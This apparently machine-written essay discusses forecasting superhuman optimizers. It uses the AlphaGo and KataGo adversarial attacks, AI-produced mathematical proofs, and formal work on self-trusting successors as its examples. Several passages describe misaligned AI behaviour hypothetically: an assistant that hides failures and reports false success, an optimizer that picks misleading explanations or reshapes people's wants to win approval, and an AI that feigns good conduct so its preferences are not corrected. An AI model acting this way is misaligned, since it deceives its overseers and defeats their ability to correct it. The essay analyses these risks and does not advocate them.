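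Forecasters did worse at predicting how strong a player would be. According to Regan's slides, in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two leading AI researchers, John McCarthy and Allen Newell, $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5–1.5.

In a 2005 chess tournament, players could enter in any combination of people and computers. Several strong grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov credits their skill in directing the machines. People who ranked the teams by their strongest player or fastest computer had assessed the wrong thing, because the optimizer was the whole team, including how its members and machines worked together.

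### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play at that stage. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. A network within AlphaGo, trained to predict human moves, gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. The stone proved useful later in the game, which AlphaGo won, though the win doesn't show how much that move contributed. Professionals came to admire the move.

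AlphaGo also won the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth, Lee was behind when he wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position at move 78. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had given this move about as low a probability as its own move 37. The program replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79, and that the estimate had dropped only around move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of odd moves that lost points. These were mistakes, though some observers hesitated to call them that because move 37 had looked like a mistake too. AlphaGo eventually resigned the game, but it won the match 4–1.

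Lee's winning move may not have been sound either. He said in 2019 that it should not have worked against a correct reply, and he attributed his victory to a bug.

Observers of the fourth game had learned from the second that AlphaGo's strange moves deserved trust. By the earlier calculation about a queen sacrifice, such trust is reasonable only while the player rarely makes such moves in error. There, the expert played unsound sacrifices 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that this one was sound came to 0.85. If a program has lost its way and plays unsound moves 30 per cent of the time, and the other figures stay the same, the chance is

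0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.05 / 0.32 ≈ 0.16.

An observer therefore has to ask whether the player's situation still resembles the ones in which it earned its reputation. In the fourth game, there was reason to doubt this, because Lee had just made a move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high for several moves after it had fallen behind, so the observer couldn't rely on that estimate.

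### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman program

AlphaGo's collapse might have been an accident of one game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to produce such collapses on demand in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an *adversary*, a second program that learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo. It began by playing at random and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. It could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It had no other special access and won under the same rules as any player.

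Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule to KataGo that defeated this adversary completely, in 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness, which the original KataGo shared. These are the second adversary's results:

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
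|---|---|---|
| Original | None beyond the current one | 100% of 1,000 games |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Trained to resist the attack | 32 | 0% of 50 |
| The same, after more training for the adversary | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
| The same, after more training for the adversary | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The extra calculation made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games.

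The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo. Yet if we put its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo into the Elo formula, we get an absurd rating about 620 points above that superhuman program. The reasoning that predicted Anna's result against Carla fails here because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary.

People can exploit the weakness too. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same approach against several other leading programs.

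KataGo can be so strong and still lose like this because its average record and its record against this adversary cover different positions. Let *f* be the share of games in which a position arises that KataGo badly misjudges, and *m* the chance that it then loses. Its losses from this cause are

P(loss) = f × m.

With ordinary opponents, *f* might be 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), so the weakness barely affects KataGo's rating even if *m* is close to 1. KataGo also rarely meets such positions when it plays against itself, so it has little chance to learn from them. But the opponent influences which positions arise, and an opponent that can raise *f* to 0.97 will win nearly every game even if it plays badly in every other respect. Similarly, the larger program search in the earlier example was more likely to find a program that fooled the tests.

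KataGo's win estimates gave no useful warning. In the games it lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until near the end, and often until one move before the decisive loss.

The KataGo team responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the adversary could hardly win a game against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it recovered to the levels in the last two rows of the table by using a variation on the same weakness. This retraining took a lot of compute, and they think that exploiting KataGo might take too much if KataGo were trained much more against such attacks.

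In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of it, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

The capability premise assumes that the optimizer is "good enough at this kind of problem". After these results, a forecaster has to specify which problems that covers. The same run of victories was evidence for both "KataGo will beat a stranger at Go", an excellent forecast in 2022, and "KataGo will beat anyone at Go", which was false. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone or anything is looking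 for the optimizer's weaknesses, because a rare weakness will probably come up only rarely unless something is searching for it.

The adversary beat KataGo despite being a much weaker player, but it could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, and that copy never learned from losing. People facing a hostile superintelligence that learns as it goes, and whose copies they can't practise against, would have neither advantage, so the adversary's wins offer them limited reassurance.

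### Problems without a board

The findings about moves should apply to other problems, because they don't depend on anything specific to games. For example, a forecaster who can't do an engineer's calculations will have trouble predicting her design. A machine that chooses each part at random from the forecaster's guesses will probably produce a design that doesn't work.

Systems outside Go probably have hidden weaknesses too. Go programs train from the start against opponents trying to win, and Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Other systems get less practice against opponents, and attackers in the real world have many more options than a Go player. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be exceptionally vulnerable for some reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

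Confidence about results depends much more on the rules, which make a fair test possible. The rules also satisfy the preference premise, because developers can train a program directly on whether it won. An optimizer asked to redesign a city's transport would have learned from some proxy, such as average journey times, and the city would have to accept the first result. Losing at Go harms nobody, so KataGo's developers could let it lose thousands of games to an adversary, study the losses and train it again.

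## Whether people would recognise the outcome as good

Nobody disputes who has won a game of Go, so KataGo's developers could tell a good result from a bad one without understanding the moves. But an optimizer working to improve human life might succeed without anybody being able to tell. People may be able to check a solution they could never have found, they may need to learn something new before they can check it, or they may be unable to recognise it as good even after seeing it.

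### Usefulness that nobody expected

Research on creativity offers a definition that makes the difficulty clearer. It counts an outcome as creative if the outcome is useful and people had thought that implausible. Its creativity *c* is the product of its utility *u* and the amount that people learn from it, *l*:

c = u × l.

To measure *l*, compare what people believe about an idea's utility before anybody has tried it with what they believe afterwards. Suppose both beliefs follow normal distributions, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ before the trial, and m₁ and s₁ after it. The learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later belief from the earlier one:

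l = ln(s₀/s₁) − ½ + s₁²/(2s₀²) + (m₁ − m₀)²/(2s₀²).

The first three terms measure how much more certain people have become, and the last measures how surprised they were. Surprise usually matters much more, because it is squared, while certainty enters mainly through a logarithm.

Suppose people rate ideas from 0 to 1. They expect an idea to be worth 0.2, give or take 0.1, and after the trial they rate it 0.6, give or take 0.05. Then *l* is about 8.3 and *c* is about 5. If they had expected 0.6 from the start, *l* would be only 0.32 and *c* only 0.19, although the idea would have done them just as much good. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift is a real example of an idea that turned out better than people expected. Most geologists disbelieved it for decades after he proposed it in 1912, but it became the basis of plate tectonics.

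The definition assumes that the trial shows people how useful the idea is. If the trial leaves their beliefs unchanged, *l* and *c* are both zero, however good the outcome is. A misleading trial is worse, because it could persuade people that something harmful was wonderful, and they would record a great creative success. Anyone using the definition therefore needs a trustworthy way to find out *u*.

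### Proofs that a machine can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anybody with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find, especially when written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

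On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

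Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

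The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but this counts only the faults found by then. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about those that no machine has checked, which are more than half. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can judge how often such a model succeeds on a new problem.

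In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection but could not make sense of the paper. As a journal editor, the colleague would have thrown it in the bin. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the famous results a serious hallucination. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the results were correct, because a weaker reader would probably be baffled by a badly written proof whether it was right or wrong.

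### Whether the machine checked the right thing

A Lean check also has limits. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts must still confirm that the code states the problem correctly and that the proof makes no hidden assumptions. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" to include every positive whole number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus another positive whole number. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. This illustrates the preference premise on a small scale, because even a perfect check against the wrong standard does not show whether a result meets the right one.

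OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had a milder version of this trouble. OpenAI published it in September with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

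People can also verify that an answer is correct and still misjudge what it achieved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, corrected them. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because the false claim was that they were new.

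A proof also doesn't show how somebody obtained it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Lean can't help settle this dispute. If an "outcome" includes everything that happens along the way, as a complete preference ordering requires, a correct theorem is only part of the outcome.

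### A certified proof that nobody understands

The best example so far of checking a result without understanding it came in November. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take 197 days. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof within about a day.

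Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. They ran several independent proof checkers, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two further tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. (The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general one.)

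James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, welcomed the news, though an AI's part in the proof left him a little dissatisfied. So far, he pointed out, nobody had a full understanding of the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. So people can be sure that a solution is correct even when they couldn't have found it and can't follow it. This answers the objection that nobody could verify the work of a mind more capable than their own.

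A proof doesn't give mathematicians everything they want, however. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Financial Times, quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who says that knowing why something is true matters in mathematics, as well as knowing what is true. It also reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work became simpler after OpenAI announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim doubts that anybody understands the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. He is already benefiting from a result that may turn out to be wrong, so an early benefit is weak evidence that an outcome is good.

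All these checks depend on a statement that people wrote down before the search began. Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof of it. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what a good future for humanity would be, so a machine that checked 17 million lines of reasoning about it would have no agreed statement to compare with the last line.

### Learning to see why a solution works

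The medieval people who couldn't see the point of an air conditioner from a sketch could have learned to, but they would have needed to know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. *Strong uncontainability* defines the term only by whether people would expect a solution to work "without being told further background facts", so it covers solutions they could learn to recognise as well as any they never could.

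They could also have turned the machine on and felt the cold air, but that would have checked only the part of the result they were looking for. For decades people cooled their homes with chlorofluorocarbons, and chemists didn't realise until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Before then, even a householder who understood the whole machine would have missed the danger, because nobody yet knew about it.

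In chess, we can test whether a lesson has worked. One group of players attempts a set of difficult positions, learns an idea taken from a strong program, and then attempts new positions without the teacher. A second group spends the same time on chess without learning the idea. If an independent program marks the answers and the first group improves more, the players have learned something true about chess. Without an independent marker, we couldn't tell whether they understood the program's moves or had only learned to agree with it.

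The marker can show that a move wins, but people may want more from it. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, trained networks to compose chess puzzles with surprising solutions. They started from 4 million existing puzzles, then rewarded the networks for positions that had exactly one winning move and whose solution a strong chess program found but a weak one missed. The second condition closely matches the definition of a creative outcome, since the winning move is useful but looks implausible to a player who can't see far enough ahead.

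The networks generated about 4 million positions. The researchers ranked these automatically, looked through the top 50 for each of several themes, and sent a booklet of their picks to three noted chess writers: Amatzia Avni, an expert in composed problems, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. All three admired one puzzle, in which White puts both rooks where Black can take them, then moves the queen the length of the board into a corner instead of pressing the attack. From there the queen can join the attack along a diagonal while guarding against Black's checks. Avni said the first move would certainly not be the first candidate to come to mind.

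Otherwise the three experts rarely chose the same favourites. They called some positions trivial or unrealistic, and thought the puzzles lacked the depth of the best human compositions. Levitt thought the endgame puzzles were not yet good enough to win prizes but showed the potential to be. Veeriah and colleagues picked the booklet from millions of candidates, so the praise is little evidence of the quality of a typical puzzle. The disagreement is more informative, because the experts did not dispute who was winning and still differed about which positions were beautiful. Judging whether a future is good is more like judging whether a puzzle is beautiful than whether a game is won, so people who have been taught what a solution does may still disagree about its worth.

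### Solutions that people could never recognise

A chimpanzee can enjoy the air from an air conditioner, but no amount of teaching will make it understand the blueprint. Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligence's methods would likewise be impossible to explain to us, even after we had seen them work. The entry allows that a person with enough paper and a set of rules could laboriously simulate another mind that did understand, but it considers this exception trivial.

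The Riemann proof makes that exception look less trivial. The proof checkers essentially followed rules without grasping the argument, and this gave mathematicians good reason to believe the result. But this kind of checking works only for questions that people can state. If an optimizer produced something valuable that we have no concept for, we could not write down the statement to check.

Strangeness is not evidence of quality. According to Arbital, an AI may be unpredictable because it searches possibilities that people find hard to reason about, even if it is less competent than they are. A blueprint we can't understand might come from a mind far more capable than ours or from one that got the problem badly wrong. A good record on problems we can check gives some reason to prefer the first explanation, but it isn't conclusive, since KataGo also had an excellent record before an adversarial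 program beat it.

People would find a good outcome hardest to recognise if it looked bad to them rather than merely strange. Yudkowsky expected something in even a very good future to horrify people alive today. History makes this plausible. A villager from the tenth century might be appalled to learn that people in a modern city can abandon their religion without punishment, which most of the city's residents consider a great improvement. He might be just as appalled by nuclear weapons, and many of the residents would agree with him. We can't tell from his horror alone which of the two he has misjudged.

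If we accept this, we seem to lose our main way of telling a good outcome from a bad one. How much we lose depends on how people would react in each case. Suppose that we think an outcome has a 0.6 chance of being good, and then watch people's first reaction to it. These invented figures give the result by Bayes' rule:

| Assumption | Chance that a good outcome pleases people at first | Chance that a bad one does | Chance it is good if they are pleased | Chance it is good if they are horrified |
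|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactions are reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Nearly every strange future horrifies people | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bad outcomes come from an optimizer that tries to please | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

In the middle row, the reaction is not evidence about whether the outcome is good, so Flew's complaint about excuses and Wykstra's condition both apply. The last row is more troubling because a pleasant first impression is evidence against the outcome being good.

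People can ask whether a future's inhabitants have enough to eat, whether they are in pain, whether they can leave, and whether they may criticise the arrangement, instead of relying on a single overall reaction. An optimizer that valued what we value would be unlikely to fail on all of these at once. Someone might be right to set aside his horror at the inhabitants' customs but trust his horror at their misery. These questions only cover benefits and harms we already know about, so a future that passed might still lack something nobody had thought to ask about.

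### Approval after reflection

First reactions often change. A patient may dread losing a leg and be glad a year later that the surgeon removed it. So we could explain the outcome to people, give them time to argue about it, perhaps let them live with it for a while, and only then ask whether it is good. Coherent Extrapolated Volition relies on a similar idea, except that the AI would predict what people would conclude.

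People's judgment after a year is a better test than their first reaction, because horror at something merely unfamiliar tends to fade with time, while hunger and pain don't fade so easily. But people can also get used to bad conditions, as prisoners can to prison, so approval after a year may mean that they have discovered the benefits or that they have stopped hoping for anything better.

An optimizer seeking approval could also corrupt the test, most simply by choosing which explanation to give. Suppose one misleading explanation in 1,000 would persuade a careful group to accept a bad outcome. An optimizer that could try 5,000 independent explanations on an accurate model of the group would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes this kind of danger as a consequence of good psychological modelling. An AI that understands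 its operators can guess which results they expect to see and arrange to show them. The group might think long and honestly and still reach the wrong answer, because the optimizer had chosen what they would think about.

An optimizer could also change the judges, altering what people want until they want what it has made. Their approval would then be sincere, but it would not be evidence that the change was good. Yet we can't discard the opinion of everyone who has changed, because education changes people too. A householder who learns physics becomes a better judge of air conditioners. One partial safeguard is to keep some people away from the optimizer's influence and see whether teachers it did not choose can bring them to agree.

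Choosing the judges is another way to get a favourable verdict. Mathematicians have already argued about a mild, possibly innocent version of this. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three more results and recruited outside experts to examine two of them. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI had recommended against this kind of arrangement the day before. The group argued that when a company decides who sees results first, it gives some people privileged access, uses their reputations and biases the selection.

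One result was a claimed disproof of a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. The experts examining it included two of the people who first proposed the assumption. They stressed in an open letter that taking part did not certify the result, and one member said they were unpaid and had signed no confidentiality agreement. The result was public, with a Lean proof, so others could check it without them. OpenAI withheld the other proof, 1,147 pages on the foundations of quantum physics, while a committee of five physicists studied it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee said it wanted to be convinced of the proof before releasing it, so until then outsiders could rely only on the committee's judgement.

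Finally, approval can be meaningless when refusing would have severe consequences. If rejecting an optimizer's future means the return of diseases it has cured, people may accept many things they dislike. Their acceptance shows that they prefer this future to the alternative they were given, but not that it is better than other futures they were never offered.

We could test how reliably people's approval indicates a good outcome by mixing deliberately bad outcomes in with the real one. The same people would hear equally skilful explanations of all of them, without knowing which was real. We might start with a 0.6 chance that the real outcome is good. If people approved of 90 per cent of good outcomes and only 10 per cent of bad ones, their approval would raise that chance to 0.93. If they approved of 80 per cent of the bad ones instead, it would raise the chance only to 0.63.

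The designers of such a trial can plant only faults that they understand. People might reject them all and still accept a fault that nobody involved could see. The mathematicians who certified the Riemann proof did not have to guess at their checkers' blind spots, because two of the checkers had been proved never to accept an incorrect argument. Proving this is possible because logicians have defined exactly what a correct argument is. Nobody can prove anything similar about a group of human judges without first defining a good outcome just as exactly.

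## How power and preferences could be known beforehand

If people might misjudge a finished outcome, or be unable to undo it, they need reasons to trust an optimizer before it acts. They could look at its past results, study how it works, or try to prove something about what it will do.

### What a good record leaves open

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant to do jobs and report on them. Each job can end in three ways:

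- *Done:* the assistant does the job and truthfully reports success.
- *Admitted:* it fails and says so.
- *Concealed:* it fails and reports success anyway.

The employers want an assistant with the ordering Done > Admitted > Concealed. An assistant that cared only about keeping them satisfied might have the ordering Done > Concealed > Admitted. It would still rather do the job, since somebody might discover a lie. An assistant with either ordering therefore does the job whenever it can.

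After the assistant has succeeded at all of its first 1,000 jobs, employers who started out thinking every success rate equally likely should give it a 1,001/1,002 chance, or 99.9 per cent, of succeeding at the next similar job. But they have learned nothing about which of the two orderings it has, because both predict the same 1,000 results. If they gave the honest ordering a 0.5 chance at the start, they should still give it 0.5. Greater skill makes the problem worse, because employers get fewer chances to see what the assistant does when it fails.

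Arbital suggests finding a compact description of what an agent's past actions achieved and guessing that this is the agent's goal. This is a sensible start, but "it gets jobs done and people are pleased" is compact and fits both assistants, so it can't distinguish them.

The employers could learn more by assigning a job they know is impossible, because the two orderings then predict different reports. This works for three outcomes, but ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, even without ties. Each choice between two outcomes at best halves the remaining rankings, so identifying the right one can take 22 well-chosen tests, and the real world has far more than ten outcomes.

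Employers also can't offer the assistant some of the choices that matter most. For example, they can't learn from its office work whether it would seize control of a country if it were able to. And Arbital points out that even an AI with bad preferences has a reason to behave well if it realises that people would otherwise change those preferences.

### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal without inferring it from its games, because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. Simplified, the program looked at its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, scored each resulting position, and assumed that the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. Suppose move A leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0. The program rates A at −5 and B at 0, so it plays B. Anyone who reads this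 rule can see that the program's goal is to win. A reader could also spot accidentally reversed scores without predicting any moves of a real game.

Yudkowsky says in *Vingean reflection* that the programmers in this way reached "a well-justified but abstract belief" that Deep Blue was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Its strength was harder to predict from the design. An earlier version with the same aim lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the improved one beat him in 1997. The rule gave the programmers evidence for the preference premise, but they needed games to be confident of the capability premise.

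Developers of a modern language model write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody writes the rule the finished model uses to choose its answers. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside such models, but they can't yet read a complete preference ordering from the numbers.

The training score does not reliably show that ordering either. If developers rewarded the office assistant whenever its employers were satisfied, and it could do every job in training, both orderings would get a perfect score. Arbital makes a related point about natural selection, which optimized strings of DNA so hard that it produced people. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet many people use contraception. Strong optimization can produce something with its own goals, which may differ from the standard that shaped it.

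### Approving a successor

An AI that designs a more capable successor, or rewrites its own program, has the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. By Vinge's Principle, it can't predict exactly what the successor will do, so it must approve the design on more abstract grounds. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean reflection*.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains why they used formal proofs to study how an agent can reason about a successor it can't predict in detail. The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, doesn't allow for such a successor. A proof does, because it can cover every case without naming any. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, since it equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Likewise, an AI might prove "for every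 action *a*, if my successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe". According to Arbital, an AI should mention its successor's specific actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every".

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple system of this kind. It has a fallback action *f*, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. This component may suggest any action *a*, but it must supply a proof that

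EU(a) ≥ EU(f),

where EU is expected utility. A checker examines the proof. If it is valid, the system takes action *a*, and otherwise it takes *f*. Nobody can say beforehand what the clever component will come up with. But as long as everything the system can prove is true, whatever it does will be at least as good as the fallback, by the system's own measure of utility.

Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and a fallback *f′* at least as good as *f*. To approve it, the system has to prove that

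for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then EU(a) ≥ EU(f′).

The agent can read its successor's program and show that the successor will take either *f′* or an action that comes with a proof. It then only needs to infer "EU(a) ≥ EU(f′)" from "there is a proof that EU(a) ≥ EU(f′)". If every generation could make this inference, each could approve the next. Researchers say such a design *tiles*, because it repeats over time as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

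### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why that last step is a problem. Let T be the system of axioms and rules that the AI uses for its proofs, and write □φ for "T can prove the statement φ". The AI needs T to prove

□φ → φ,

which means "if T can prove φ, then φ is true". It needs this for every φ of the relevant kind. This looks harmless, since anyone who uses T presumably believes what it proves. But the logician Martin Löb had shown that if T can prove □φ → φ, then T can already prove φ itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

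1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add the assumption that φ is false, to get a new system, T + not-φ. This system proves that T can't prove φ.
3. If T can't prove φ, then adding not-φ to T causes no contradiction. So T + not-φ has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, T + not-φ must therefore be inconsistent. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

A system that trusted its own proofs about everything could therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. It could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which Fallenstein and Soares note would make the fallback the worst possible action. If the AI instead uses a standard system such as ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, it avoids the contradiction but can't complete the proof. It then can't approve even an obviously safe successor, a problem called the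 *Löbian obstacle*.

Fallenstein and Soares also show what would happen if an AI trusted its later self too much. An AI wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. Each minute, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation a minute later. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons like this every minute and never presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An AI that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its later self is trustworthy, so it presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

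Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so limited computing power alone does not remove the obstacle.

### What later work achieved

One partial solution lets each generation of AI trust a slightly weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An AI that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the successor uses T₀, and the same argument can't justify another rewrite.

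Fallenstein and Soares thought another result more promising. Mathematicians can construct an endless series of sound systems in which each one trusts the next, so an AI can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. But the trust covers only certain statements, such as "at every time step, the AI has not yet destroyed the world", where a computer could in principle check each step separately. It doesn't cover "somebody will eventually press the button", because no finite number of checks could refute that. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to comparisons of total reward, as long as rewards in the distant future count for less and less.

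Other researchers replaced proof with probability. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky announced Paul Christiano's new approach to the problem. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this approach turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) did obtain tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible situation, in one calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, and not on, say, whether it is written in C++ or Python. Then any policy that includes rewriting oneself is worth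 exactly as much as one that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself. But this agent has already worked out everything it will ever do, so it doesn't have to trust a later self that it can't predict.

A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, and its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red the other time, the expected value of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that these coordination failures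 don't occur.

With that and several other assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It can trust its later actions without predicting them, as long as it knows it will choose them by the same rule. The assumptions are strong, though. Each rewrite may change only one later decision, and the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it had already found the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes, shows that if the estimate is too low by at most ε, the agent prefers rewriting itself by at most ε, so small errors do limited harm. The preference would disappear only if the error shrank towards zero as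 the agent learns, for every possible rewrite at once.

Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem must cover agents that haven't finished their calculations. They hope to build on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for an agent's permanent commitments. The researchers describe their results as sketches that are far from practical advice.

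Engineers might avoid part of the problem by never letting the AI change its checker. People would then have to trust the checker, and the AI would only have to show that each rewrite leaves the checker in place. An AI built this way could improve almost everything about itself except its standard of proof. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) suggests something similar for self-modifying programs, which would have to supply a proof with every change.

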